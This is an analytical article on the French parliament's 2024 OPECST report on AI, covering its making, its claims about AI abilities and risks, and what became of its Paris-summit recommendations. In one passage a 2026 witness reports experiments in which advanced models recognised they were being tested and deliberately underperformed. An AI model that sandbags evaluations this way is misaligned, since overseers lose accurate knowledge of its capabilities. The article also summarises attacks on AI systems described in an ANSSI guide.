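# The French parliament's 2024 report on new developments in artificial intelligence

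## Who wrote the report, how it was made and what force it has

*ChatGPT, et après ?* (2024), by Alexandre Sabatou, Patrick Chaize and Corinne Narassiguin, is a French parliamentary report on recent developments in artificial intelligence. The title means roughly "ChatGPT, and then what?". The Office parlementaire d'évaluation des choix scientifiques et technologiques (OPECST, or the Office) adopted it on 28 November 2024. The Office is a body of deputies and senators that advises both houses of parliament on science and technology. The report is about 380 pages long and contains 18 recommendations, five on the AI Action Summit held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025 and thirteen on French national policy.

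The report's main subject is generative AI, systems that produce text, images, sound or video in response to an instruction. Most of those that write text use a large language model (LLM), which is trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce language. ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI launched in November 2022, is an application built on such a model. Sabatou, Chaize and Narassiguin sometimes call ChatGPT itself an LLM, although they also explain that OpenAI built it on a separate model, GPT-4.

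### What OPECST may do

Parliament created the Office by a law of 8 July 1983, after debates on nuclear power, the space programme and a national cable network had convinced members that they could not judge the government's technical decisions independently. The Office has 18 deputies and 18 senators, drawn from the political groups in proportion to their size, and a scientific council of 24 specialists assists them. Unlike the standing committees of parliament, the Office takes no direct part in making law (OPECST, 2023). Its legal task is to inform parliament about the consequences of scientific and technological choices.

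The Office appoints members, called rapporteurs, to investigate a subject and write the report. They have the same powers as the finance committees' special rapporteurs. They can inspect any body that depends on the state and demand its working documents, except those on defence or state security. In 2011 two rapporteurs made unannounced visits to nuclear power stations. The founding bill, as the Sénat adopted it, also lets the Office ask for the powers of a parliamentary committee of inquiry for up to six months, but the Office had never done so by June 2023. The ordinary powers are less useful for studying AI than for studying nuclear energy, because private companies, most of them American, hold most of the knowledge about AI.

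Neither the Office nor the National Assembly describes any rule that obliges the government to answer an OPECST report. The Assembly's September 2023 factsheet, *L’Office parlementaire d’évaluation des choix scientifiques et technologiques*, sets out a procedure that starts with the request for a study and ends when the finished text is filed with each house. The brochure doesn't mention a government reply either. The Office can study a subject again and check what became of its earlier advice, and it has since held another hearing on AI. Its members can also use its recommendations in bills and budget debates, and rapporteurs often draft them with that use in mind.

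### The request and the rapporteurs

An OPECST study usually begins with a request from a parliamentary committee or from the bureau (governing body) of one house. In July 2023 both bureaus asked for a study of AI at the same time, which Stéphane Piednoir, the senator who presides over the Office, called rare, according to the minutes of the adoption meeting, OPECST's *Examen du rapport « ChatGPT, et après ? »* (2024). The presidents of the two houses, Yaël Braun-Pivet and Gérard Larcher, initiated the requests to show support for the Office on its fortieth anniversary. The double request gave the study prestige but did not commit either house to acting on the result.

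On 26 October 2023 the Office named four rapporteurs instead of the usual two, with one man and one woman from each chamber. Sabatou is a deputy of the far-right National Rally (Rassemblement national). Chaize is a senator of the conservative party Les Républicains, and Narassiguin is a Socialist senator. The fourth rapporteur was the deputy Huguette Tiegna of Renaissance, President Emmanuel Macron's party.

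Macron dissolved the National Assembly in June 2024, and Tiegna lost her seat in the July election. Only sitting members may present or sign a report, so her name is not among the three on the cover. The dissolution also ended the mandates of half the Office's members and abruptly stopped its work, as Piednoir recalled in OPECST's *Présentation des rapports des auditeurs du cycle national 2024* (2024).

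Tiegna's departure meant that nobody from the president's party signed the report, whose chapters on French policy describe the national AI strategy as having no pilot and call for the government to drop its "Start-up Nation" policy. That alone is no reason to dismiss the criticism, since the Cour des comptes, France's public auditor, had already judged the strategy's results insufficient in April 2023.

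### Whom the rapporteurs heard

The rapporteurs worked mainly through interviews, trips and reading. The report ends with a list of nearly two hundred people they heard. About sixty of them spoke at hearings in France. They came from the data protection authority (Cnil), the economy ministry's enterprise directorate, the national AI coordinator's office, public research institutes such as Inria, and companies including Microsoft, Google, Meta, IBM and Mistral AI, the best-known French developer of LLMs.

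The other names come from four trips between February and April 2024. In Britain the rapporteurs met the government's AI Safety Institute and Google DeepMind. They spent a week in New York, Washington and San Francisco, where they met members of Congress, the White House science office, people from Stanford and Berkeley, and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia. They went to Brussels and the Netherlands at the end of April. More than thirty of the names belong to French diplomats or to staff of French agencies posted abroad.

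Interviews like these are a good way to learn what well-placed people think and how another country has organised something. The clearest case is the trip to the Netherlands, where the rapporteurs learned of researchers who spend three to five years in a company and then return to university. They also present the NL AI Coalition, which brings together Dutch companies, universities and research centres, as an example for France.

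The method is much weaker on technical and quantitative questions. The only people listed from Nvidia, which makes the processors on which most large models run, are its vice-president for external relations and its head of public affairs, and the only ones from OpenAI are two members of its international affairs team. Narassiguin told the Office that she had asked Nvidia how much electricity its processors use and received no precise answer. Chaize conceded at the same meeting that there were no serious studies of AI's environmental impact and that estimates varied widely. In their foreword, Sabatou and colleagues write that revolutions in AI now come every three months on average, without giving a source or defining a revolution.

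The list includes no trade union or authors' society, although the report recommends a large national dialogue between employers, unions and the state, and a reform of copyright. The rapporteurs met Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and a prominent sceptic about catastrophic risk from AI, but not Geoffrey Hinton or Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with him and take that risk far more seriously. They did hear Siméon Campos, the founder of SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on AI risk.

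The report also compares France's strategy with those of 17 other countries, six in the European Union and eleven elsewhere. The rapporteurs visited three of them: the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States. Finland is their model for teaching the public about AI, but they did not visit it and the list includes no Finnish official. A comparison made largely at a distance can be sound on what a government has announced or enacted, but it provides little evidence of whether the policy worked.

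OPECST's published procedure does not include a review by outside scientists before the vote. The rapporteurs heard from two members of the scientific council, the roboticist Raja Chatila and the philosopher Daniel Andler, among others, but rapporteurs write their own analysis and OPECST's elected members decide whether to publish it.

### The three parts and the vote

Each rapporteur presented one part of the report to the Office on 28 November 2024. Chaize covered the technology, including the history of AI and its value chain, which runs from energy and chips through data centres and models to applications. Narassiguin covered the political, economic, social, cultural and scientific issues. Sabatou covered governance and regulation, the part that contains the recommendations. The full versions of the recommendations fill only 14 pages, and most have a short justification and no costing.

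The Office adopted the report unanimously after a meeting of about two hours. The minutes list ten of its 36 members as present, including the three rapporteurs. Three of the ten were deputies and seven were senators. Twelve other members had sent apologies.

OPECST's votes are usually unanimous, and loose wording made unanimity easier here. Narassiguin told the meeting that sovereignty over the whole value chain made more sense at European level. Sabatou disagreed and said France should do as much as possible itself. The recommendation they both signed calls for a "French or European" industry. Daniel Salmon, a Green senator, objected to the first recommendation, which asks governments to stop focusing exclusively on risks. He thought it might sound like sweeping the risks under the carpet, but he voted for the report. The vote therefore shows that members from the National Rally to the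 Greens were willing to let the text appear in the Office's name. It is weak evidence that they agreed on any particular measure. Neither chamber as a whole voted on the text.

### Earlier reports and the test for uptake

Many of the ideas were not new in 2024. The Office had published its first AI report, by the deputy Claude de Ganay and the senator Dominique Gillot, in March 2017, a few months before researchers at Google proposed the Transformer, the design behind today's LLMs. Its 15 proposals included continuing training for workers, a stronger place for public research and support for European AI champions. The 2024 report repeats all three aims and says that the 2017 proposals not yet carried out remain relevant.

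Reports that the government ordered influenced policy more directly. Cédric Villani, a mathematician and deputy who presided over the Office, wrote one in 2018, and Macron drew on it for the national AI strategy he announced on 29 March that year. In September 2023 the prime minister set up an AI Commission of 15 experts under the economist Philippe Aghion and Anne Bouverot, who chairs the board of the École normale supérieure. Aghion and Bouverot described its work to parliament in OPECST's *Audition de Philippe Aghion et Anne Bouverot* (2024). The Commission heard more than 600 people, consulted about 7,000 through a government app, and delivered 25 recommendations to Macron in March 2024, including a large public spending programme.

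Its advice overlaps with the Office's on training, public research, French cultural data and global governance of AI, which makes the influence of either hard to trace. If a minister launches a training plan in 2025, for example, the idea may come from the Office, the Commission, Villani or the ministry's own staff.

Judging whether a recommendation had an effect therefore means checking whether somebody did what it asked, whether any such decision came before or after 28 November 2024, and whether an official document, such as a law, a strategy paper or a minister's written answer, cites the report as a reason. The answers lead to one of five verdicts, given here as of December 2026.

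| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Taken up | Done after the report, and an official document links the decision to it |
| Matched | Done after the report, with no trace of it in the decision |
| Already under way | Decided before the Office adopted the report |
| Partly done | Some of what the recommendation asked for exists, and some does not |
| Not done | No measure meets the recommendation |

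The report's date matters when judging its effect. In May 2024, for example, before the report came out, Macron announced 400 million euros for nine centres of excellence in AI and a goal of training 100,000 people a year, up from 40,000. Money spent later under that plan is not a result of the Office's work, even where it serves the same end as one of the report's recommendations.

The search for a citation is less conclusive, because civil servants can use a report without saying so, and a minister can cite one out of courtesy for a decision already taken. "Matched" therefore leaves open whether the report helped. The timing also made a formal response less likely, as Michel Barnier's government, in office on the day of the vote, fell six days later.

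## What the report says about AI's abilities and dangers, and how that has held up

Sabatou and colleagues finished their report in November 2024, when several prominent researchers and investors thought that LLMs were no longer improving quickly. On 2 April 2026 the Office returned to the subject at a public hearing, questioning researchers, officials and business representatives. The minutes, OPECST's *Audition publique sur « Où va l’IA ? »* (2026), let readers compare what the rapporteurs expected with what happened in the next sixteen months.

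### How the models work and where they fail

The rapporteurs give a sound account of the Transformer, the architecture most LLMs use. Software first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that puts tokens with related meanings close together. An attention mechanism adjusts each vector based on the surrounding tokens, so "bank" gets different numbers beside "river" than beside "loan". Nobody has to label the training texts, because the model learns by predicting their tokens.

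A system that learns to continue a text plausibly can also confidently produce false statements, known as hallucinations. Sabatou and colleagues illustrate them with cases from 2023. Journalists at the New York Times asked three chatbots for the paper's first article about artificial intelligence, and all three invented articles. A lawyer cited six court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. A law professor found that ChatGPT had named him in a sexual harassment case that never happened. These cases show that hallucinations could do harm, but not how common they were. The rapporteurs add that newer models hallucinate less, but they give no figure for this either.

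The report's main remedy for models' errors is retrieval-augmented generation. A search component looks in a database for passages related to the user's question, and the model draws on them in its answer. A weak search returns irrelevant passages, and one that is too strict finds nothing. By 2026 developers had also connected models to calculators, other applications and other AI systems, but the errors had not gone away. Raja Chatila, of the Office's scientific council, warned the hearing that statistical systems can still mix true and false information in ways a reader cannot separate.

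The rapporteurs also rely on *Alice in Wonderland* (2024), in which Marianna Nezhurina and colleagues gave 36 LLMs a simple puzzle. If Alice has four sisters and one brother, how many sisters does her brother have? The answer is five, because Alice is his sister too, but the models answered four in most of the hundreds of trials. The rapporteurs conclude that generative AI does not reason and only makes statistical predictions. The experiment is good evidence that the models of mid-2024 were unreliable on easy questions, but it can't show what later models would be able to do.

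The report distinguishes bias in the training data from bias that developers add when they try to correct that data. Its example of the second kind is Google's Gemini, which could not produce the expected images of white Vikings or of the American founding fathers. The report treats such failures as an argument for separate AI systems for each language or culture. That doesn't follow, since a French developer could overcorrect just as badly.

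The report's description of neural networks as black boxes has held up best. At the hearing, the philosopher Daniel Andler said that nobody fully understands how LLMs work or, therefore, how they will develop. Jean-Frédéric Gerbeau, Inria's deputy head for science, said there had been little progress on guarantees for statistical AI or on measuring how uncertain a model's answer is.

### Agents, frugality and the return of logic

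The rapporteurs expected AI to become multimodal, agentic and frugal. Multimodal systems handle images, sound and video as well as text. Several products already did so in late 2024, so this was a safe forecast. An agent carries out a series of actions towards a goal. If asked whether Madame Dupont has paid her bill, an ordinary LLM answers yes or no, while an agent might also update the company's files, send her an email and book an appointment. Sabatou and colleagues were certain that agents would be the next stage of AI, and they were right. Gerbeau told OPECST that AI tools had moved from writing fragments of programs to covering the whole process, from specification to testing. Some senior developers hardly wrote code any more and no longer had time to reread what the AI produced. Arthur Grimonpont of the Centre pour la sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), which studies AI risk, said that the length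 of tasks models could complete fairly reliably had grown from a few minutes to several hours in two years.

The rapporteurs wrongly predicted that models would become more efficient while using less and less computing power. One of their examples is the mixture of experts, a design in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks and leaves the others idle. They describe Mixtral, a Mistral AI model of this type, as configured like a model with seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), but it has about 47 billion. Small, specialised models did improve, partly because developers now use large models to train them. But Patrick Pérez, who runs the AI laboratory Kyutai, saw no decline in the energy that large general models use, and Grimonpont put the planned infrastructure spending of the four biggest American AI companies at 650 billion dollars for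 2026 alone. Total consumption can rise even as efficiency improves, because companies can put the savings into bigger models and more use.

Sabatou and colleagues also wanted to revive symbolic AI, which applies explicit rules of logic, and combine it with neural networks, which learn patterns from examples. Narassiguin explained at the adoption meeting that a single counterexample can disprove a conclusion drawn from billions of examples. The combination has since worked well in mathematics. Gerbeau described how leading mathematicians, including Terence Tao and Timothy Gowers, use AI with proof assistants, programs that check every step of a formal proof. Laurent Simon, a computer scientist at Bordeaux, hoped to extend the method. An LLM would translate a precise question, such as one about drug interactions, into formal language, and a symbolic program would then derive the answer.

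Andler doubted Simon's plan because he thought it required solving the same problems that had defeated symbolic AI fifty years earlier. Jean Ponce, who works on computer vision at the École normale supérieure, pointed out that many tasks, such as making a picture or translating a text, have no provably correct answer. The rapporteurs had called the combination indispensable. It is valuable where people can state a problem exactly, but the general progress of 2025 mostly came from elsewhere.

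### The plateau that did not come

In November 2024 there were good reasons to expect a slowdown. Scaling laws are observed regularities, and Sabatou and colleagues rightly said that nothing guaranteed they would continue. LeCun and the psychologist Gary Marcus had argued for years that LLMs would hit a wall, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz said in 2024 that this was happening. On 9 November the news site The Information, citing OpenAI employees, reported that the company's next model improved on GPT-4 much less than GPT-4 had on GPT-3. Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, replied "there is no wall" on X five days later.

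The rapporteurs reported both sides of the debate over whether AI progress was reaching a plateau, but then welcomed "this slowdown" as potentially beneficial, as if it were established. Their evidence was mostly press reports and the opinions of people with a stake in the answer. They also missed the most important counterexample, OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model released in September 2024 that works through intermediate steps before it answers. They called it "GPT-4o1" and put it in a list of companies developing agents, but didn't mention it when they discussed the plateau.

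The report describes the idea behind models that reason in steps. In a method called the tree of thoughts, a model generates several possible steps towards an answer, develops each one and picks the best sequence. The report presents this as a way to write good instructions, and gives a sample prompt in which three imaginary experts compare their reasoning. Developers instead trained models to work in steps without being told to. By April 2026, Grimonpont said, nobody talked about prompt engineering any more.

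Sabatou opened the hearing's first round table by recalling LeCun's remark in the 2024 interviews that people who keep digging eventually hit granite. The answers from OPECST's witnesses gave little support to that forecast. Pérez compared the year's progress in some fields to a move from primary school to university. Gerbeau said that AI had gone from student to researcher level in mathematics within a year, and that colleagues at Inria could finish proofs in hours that would once have taken weeks. The rapporteurs had made the same claim too early, writing in 2024 that a version of GPT-4 had reached the level of a mathematical researcher. They based this on a social media post about its score on MATH, a set of school competition problems.

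Chatila and Simon objected that reasoning models produce only an appearance of reasoning, since they can reach a correct conclusion through false steps. The steps should therefore be checked, but this flaw is no reason to expect results to stop improving. LeCun has left Meta and founded AMI Labs to build world models, which learn to predict how an environment will respond to an action. They predict an abstract representation of the scene that leaves out superfluous detail. Ponce, who has worked on world models with LeCun, told the hearing that they had so far handled relatively simple tasks in robotics. LLMs had kept improving in the meantime.

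### Disinformation, cyberattacks, jobs and energy

The rapporteurs' one substantial piece of data on deepfakes (realistic but false images, sound or video) comes from Nicholas Dufour and colleagues, who examined 136,000 fact-checks published between 1995 and November 2023 and found a surge in AI-made fakes from the spring of 2023. The study covers only what fact-checkers chose to examine, so it is weak evidence of how many people believed the fakes. The rapporteurs also state that deepfakes can change votes, but they offer no study to support this. They propose putting a hidden watermark in AI-generated content, though Narassiguin herself called this difficult to apply. Françoise Soulié of the business association Hub France IA says detection has since become harder, even for a broadcaster the size of France Télévisions.

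The rapporteurs warn of large-scale cyberattacks, but their two main sources don't show how much AI helps a hacker. The first, *Generative AI Misuse* (2024), by Nahema Marchal and colleagues at Google, provides a typology of ten tactics, including impersonation, fake accounts, sexual images of real people, forged documents and personalised targeting. Most of these are fraud or abuse, and none is a technique for breaking into a computer. The second, an April 2024 guide by ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, mainly covers attacks on AI systems, such as extracting confidential training data, stealing a model's parameters, or using a chatbot connected to a company's email to get into the rest of its network. ANSSI advises developers to assess the risks before training and to limit the use of AI for critical code. This was sensible advice, and it is hard to reconcile with the practice of developers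 who no longer reread AI-written programs. The rapporteurs reasonably inferred the threat of cyberattacks from the models' skill at programming. Soulié made the same prediction in 2026, telling large companies to expect more and more attackers.

Narassiguin told the Office of an emerging consensus that AI would transform tasks and occupations more than it would replace workers. The rapporteurs were rightly cautious about the economic figures. Goldman Sachs estimated that AI would add 7% to world output and the International Monetary Fund put the gain at up to 16%, while the French Treasury thought it too early to give any number. In 2026 Gerbeau cited a late-2025 Federal Reserve report that found effects on the hiring of young programmers. One occupation in one country doesn't overturn the consensus, but it shows that AI can transform an occupation and still hurt people who have not yet been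 hired.

The rapporteurs describe AI's energy needs as considerable and growing, although Chaize had admitted that reliable studies were lacking. Measurement was still poor in 2026. Pérez explained that published figures usually cover only a model's final training run and leave out the failed trials and earlier models that led to it. Reasoning models use more energy still, because they write long internal texts that the user never sees, even for a trivial question. The report was right that AI's energy needs were growing, but nobody at the hearing could give the overall size.

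"Cognitive uniformity" is the most speculative of these dangers. LLMs work by induction, from examples to a general pattern. Narassiguin argued that if everyone relies on them, people all over the world will come to think inductively too and share American cultural references. She also worried about attention spans, citing the writer Bruno Patino, who gives goldfish eight seconds and millennials nine. The minutes published by OPECST cite no experiment for either number, and the comparison would in any case concern screens, since millennials grew up long before ChatGPT. People may well write and think more alike if they all use the same few models, but that would be because the models' outputs are similar, since using a tool that works by induction does not make people reason inductively.

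### How probable is the existential risk?

Sabatou and colleagues then turn to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do any human cognitive task. They consider it possible but uncertain. The singularity, the point at which AI surpasses humans in all their capacities, is in their view less probable, and existential risk, the danger that humanity is destroyed or permanently loses its potential, less probable still. If each event requires the one before it, as they assume, the argument has a simple form:

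P(risk) = P(AGI) × P(singularity given AGI) × P(risk given singularity)

If, for illustration, the three values are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, then AGI has a probability of 50%, the singularity 20% (0.5 × 0.4) and the catastrophe 2% (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1). This is the order the rapporteurs give, and it is valid because multiplying by a number no greater than one cannot increase the result. But a 2% chance of losing humanity's future would be enormous, and no regulator would license a nuclear power station at that level of risk. Because the rapporteurs give no probabilities, their argument shows that the catastrophe is less likely than AGI but does not show that the risk is small.

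The report is also inconsistent about the first factor. In one passage it says that no rational analysis justifies predicting AGI in the short or medium term. On the next page it says that the scaling hypothesis makes AGI's arrival "assez probable" (fairly probable), and it reproduces a projection of computing power up to 2032 that Siméon Campos of SaferAI had presented. The two statements are compatible if AGI is likely but distant. Even so, if AGI is fairly probable, the first number is higher and the final one is harder to dismiss.

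A larger problem is that the formula counts only disasters that follow a singularity. An AI system could help someone make a pathogen, or disable power grids and hospitals, without surpassing humans in everything. If a catastrophe had a 1% chance in the 80% of cases without a singularity, the total risk would rise by 0.8 percentage points to 2.8%. The rapporteurs expressly limited their security chapter to cybersecurity, so their reasoning leaves out biological weapons. Grimonpont told OPECST that general models had reached an advanced level in virology, and that some biosecurity experts, whom he did not name, thought AI had already made an artificial pandemic five times more likely.

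### The three camps and the charge of transhumanism

The rapporteurs divide opinion into three camps. Techno-pessimists are certain that AI is an existential risk, and see a choice between a moratorium and transhumanism, the movement to improve human nature through technology. The rapporteurs put the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Elon Musk in this camp, along with two people they interviewed, Campos and the essayist Laurent Alexandre. Moderate pessimists think that nobody knows whether AGI will arrive, but that the consequences would be serious enough to justify precautions. Bengio is their main representative. The rapporteurs quote him from a hearing, so they consulted him as well as LeCun. He called himself "agnostic" about AGI, although Sabatou recalled in 2026 that Bengio had thought it could come very soon.

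LeCun, who represents the techno-optimists, sees no long-run obstacle to AGI but thinks that current systems lack common sense, an understanding of the physical world and the ability to plan. Sabatou and colleagues clearly prefer this camp because its focus on present difficulties suits pragmatic regulation. That makes the view convenient for politicians, but has no bearing on whether LeCun is right. The same preference leads them to call on governments to drop an exclusively risk-based approach.

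The rapporteurs' harshest accusation is that techno-pessimism is sometimes a front ("faux nez") for transhumanism. They base this largely on Musk. He has warned about AI and funded institutes that study existential risk, while his company Neuralink develops brain implants that he presents as a way for humans to keep up with machines. The computer scientist Jean-Gabriel Ganascia told the rapporteurs that such warnings help technology companies sell complementary products. Alexandre cited a biography of Musk to them as proof that Musk wanted a moratorium so that his own AI company could catch up.

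All of this may be true of Musk, but a person's motive for giving a warning does not determine whether the danger exists. The accusation also fits others in the camp poorly. The rapporteurs report nothing that links Campos to transhumanism. They used his projection as evidence that AGI was plausible, then placed him in a school of thought whose arguments they say rest mostly on belief. They also don't question the optimists' motives in the same way, though LeCun worked for Meta and Andreessen invests in AI companies. The rapporteurs themselves created the choice between a moratorium and transhumanism, and their own account of Bengio's position includes a third option, preventive measures.

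The report also contains factual errors. The rapporteurs place the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, at the University of Berkeley and name the inventor Ray Kurzweil as its former director. It is an independent organisation in the city of Berkeley, and Kurzweil sat on its board but did not run it. He also looks forward to the singularity, so he is hard to class as a pessimist. The rapporteurs describe a March 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, as a demand for a moratorium on AI research, but it asked laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The rapporteurs themselves say that Bengio signed the letter, so the border between the first two camps is less clear than they suggest.

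Narassiguin dismissed a moratorium as "totalement illusoire" (totally illusory) at the meeting recorded by OPECST, because any company in the world can invest in AI. Her objection is strong against a ban on all AI research but weaker against a pause on the largest models, which need great numbers of specialised processors. She had told the same meeting that Nvidia supplies these processors to the whole industry and that two thirds of the world's chips come from Taiwan. A few governments could therefore control much of the supply, though it is harder to say whether China and the United States would ever agree to do so.

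Grimonpont's evidence in 2026 partly answered the charge against people who work on AI risk. Without appealing to human enhancement, he said that in experiments advanced models had recognised they were being tested and had deliberately underperformed. He asked for a binding international agreement modelled on the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. Piednoir remembered a film about an AI that turns everything into paperclips, which had made a strong impression at the 2024 meeting. Grimonpont replied that CeSIA had co-produced it, and Piednoir called it a caricature. Narassiguin's summary was more sympathetic than the report she had signed. She said existential risks remained "très présents" (very present) and that people had set them aside to concentrate on more immediate ones.

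## The five recommendations for the Paris summit and what came of them

The first five recommendations concern international rules on AI and rest on two complaints. Sabatou and colleagues counted about ten projects for governing AI worldwide and thought having so many was inefficient. They also judged the European Union's AI Act complex and unfavourable to innovation. Because the AI Action Summit was to open in Paris less than eleven weeks after the Office's vote, they addressed these recommendations to President Macron and the summit's organisers.

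### Too many projects?

The OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, adopted principles for AI in 2019, and the G20 took them up the same year. Unesco issued ethical recommendations in 2021. In October 2023 the G7 published a voluntary code of conduct for developers. Among the makers of the most advanced models, only Anthropic had promised to apply it. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted the first binding treaty on AI in May 2024. The UN, China, the BRICS group, the African Union, the World Economic Forum and several groups of companies also had plans.

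A long list of international initiatives isn't necessarily wasteful, since a treaty and an expert panel, for example, do different things. The rapporteurs drew on the work of Florence G'sell, a legal scholar they met at Stanford, who distinguishes treaties and guidelines from expert advice, diplomatic forums, regional coordination and summits. Some initiatives did overlap. The G20's principles repeat the OECD's, and the EU–US Trade and Technology Council gave up on its own code of conduct because the G7 was preparing one. The Council's decision suggests that governments can remove an overlap without putting everything under one organisation.

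### The two layers of the AI Act

The Act's first layer comes from the European Commission's proposal of April 2021 and sets duties according to how risky a use is. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring and reading employees' emotions at work. The rapporteurs add facial recognition to this list, but the Act bans only certain forms of it. High-risk uses, for example in recruitment, education, policing and border control, are legal but carry strict duties. For a limited-risk system such as a chatbot, the main duty is to make sure people know they are dealing with AI.

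The European Parliament and the member states added the second layer during negotiations. It covers general-purpose models, whatever people use them for, and puts extra duties on those with a "systemic risk". The law presumes such a risk when a developer has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (elementary calculations) to train the model. The rapporteurs estimate this total with a common rule of thumb:

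training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The factor of six comes from about two operations per parameter to predict a token and about four more to correct the parameters. The rapporteurs apply the formula to Meta's eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 8B and say that Meta trained it on 15 billion tokens. Meta used about 15 trillion, which gives 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations. They conclude that the model is just below the threshold, but the threshold is about fourteen times higher than this total. They also give the threshold in operations per second, which is a measure of computer speed rather than the size of a training run.

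Companies whose models pose a systemic risk must test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks. Yoshua Bengio told the rapporteurs that computing power was a poor yardstick, because developers would learn to train more capable models with less of it. The Act partly addresses this problem by letting the Commission also place a smaller model in this category, based on criteria such as its abilities and number of users.

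Most of the criticism the rapporteurs heard was about this second layer. Gilles Babinet and Joëlle Tolédano, who co-chaired France's National Digital Council, thought it favoured the American giants, which can afford compliance more easily than Mistral AI. Patrick Bezombes of Afnor, the French standards body, didn't think technical standards would penalise small companies. He argued that they benefit from standards too, because one serious failure can destroy trust in everybody's products. Neither argument came with data. The duties for general-purpose models began to apply only in August 2025, so nobody could have measured their effect on innovation when the rapporteurs wrote. The complaint about complexity has better support. The report's full text, which the Sénat published, lists deadlines running from 2024 to 2031 and an AI Office with three advisory bodies.

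The EU has since postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Most of these duties had been due in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, the amendment that made the change, has been in force since 27 July 2026 and also bans apps that make fake nude images. The postponement mainly helps companies subject to the first layer, which covers uses. The rapporteurs' witnesses had complained about the second, which covers models and had already taken effect by then. Sabatou had told OPECST that lawmakers should regulate uses of the technology and not the technology itself.

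The Commission also announced on 11 February 2025, the second day of the Paris summit, that it would withdraw a proposed directive on AI liability, which the rapporteurs had described as a complement to the Act. The directive would have let a court order a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system and presume the company at fault if it refused.

### Recommendation 1: beyond an approach turned only to risks

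The rapporteurs wanted the participants to endorse a cross-cutting approach to AI in a final declaration and abandon the approach "exclusivement tournée vers les risques" (focused exclusively on risks). They also wanted to add education to the summit's theme of culture, and digital sovereignty to its theme of AI in the public interest. The recommendation is fulfilled if the declaration treats AI broadly and the agenda includes both additions.

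The parliamentary report exaggerates the earlier summits' focus on safety, which was their main subject but not their only one. The rapporteurs themselves list showing the benefits of AI as one of the five aims of the first summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The scientific report that Bengio led for the second, held in Seoul in May 2024, also covers AI's potential for science, the economy and well-being.

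When Senator Salmon objected that the wording might seem to hide the risks, Piednoir replied that the rapporteurs wanted to include the benefits of AI without neglecting the risks, "car ils sont réels" (because they are real). His reply is a fair summary of most of the text, but in the full recommendation the rapporteurs also ask that existential risks not take up too much of this summit or later ones, because they remain very uncertain. Salmon's worry was therefore justified for the gravest risks, and the rapporteurs' case for setting those aside depends on the weak argument about probability discussed above.

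The summit produced a broad declaration. Its priorities, listed in HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*, include trustworthy AI, innovation, the future of work, sustainability and international coordination. A note at the head of the declaration, the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), limits it to civil uses, which is a large gap in a cross-cutting approach. ThePrint, an Indian news site, counted 58 signatory countries besides the EU and the African Union, while Climate Action counted 61, probably because some governments signed late. China signed, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused.

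The two governments had different reasons. The British thought the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal sufficiently with national security. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and warned against excessive regulation. Like the rapporteurs, he disliked an agenda centred on risk, but dropping that agenda was not enough to secure American agreement.

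The summit disappointed people who worry about advanced AI. Bengio wrote that, given the science, leaders needed to take major risks much more seriously and that the summit had missed the chance. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also called it a missed opportunity. The organisers answered that a wider agenda still included safety. In *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Singh and Verdier, the Indian and French officials who chaired the working group on governance, described a "broad lens" that took in safety frameworks as well as technical standards, ethics guidelines and public policies. This shows that the organisers had not dropped safety, but it doesn't answer Bengio's complaint about urgency. The wider framing lasted beyond Paris, and India called the next meeting, in New Delhi in February 2026, the AI Impact Summit.

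The broad approach was already under way when the Office voted. The rapporteurs acknowledged that the organisers had already chosen the five themes (public-interest AI, work, culture, trust and global governance). The two recommended additions, education and sovereignty, were not made, as neither appears in the titles of the themes. The closest the declaration comes to sovereignty is a clause that countries "must have ownership of their transition strategies", in the copy on the Canadian Prime Minister's website.

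### Recommendation 2: one world body, under the UN

Sabatou and colleagues proposed a new specialised agency of the UN, which they consider the only fully legitimate global organisation. The agency's work would range from coordinating regulation to reducing the digital divide between rich and poor countries. The recommendation would be met only if states created the agency or at least agreed to negotiate one.

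They have done neither, but in 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel and an annual discussion. UN members had promised both in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, two months before the Office's report. The panel first met on 3 March 2026 and published its first findings on 1 July, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). A few days later, governments, companies, academics and campaigners met for two days in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026). António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, warned there that AI was advancing faster than governments could measure or regulate it, according to Stanciuc's *The UN says AI is moving faster than the rules* (2026).

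Neither the panel nor the Dialogue can make rules. The chairs of the Geneva meeting noted that states still disagreed on the "institutional forms of AI governance", as quoted in the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). A second Dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027, and governments are to agree on priorities before they review the Compact that September. The recommendation for an agency has not been carried out, and the panel and the Dialogue were already under way.

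Piednoir had asked the rapporteurs whether a UN regime was realistic, how soon it could come and what it would look like. Chaize answered only that they hoped to use the Paris summit to advance the subject. Narassiguin admitted that no binding framework would emerge in the short term, especially because China and the United States had conflicting interests. She thought that even non-binding standards would help, and cited the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which led companies to change their practices. But the GDPR is binding and carries heavy fines, so the example supports European regulation more than voluntary standards.

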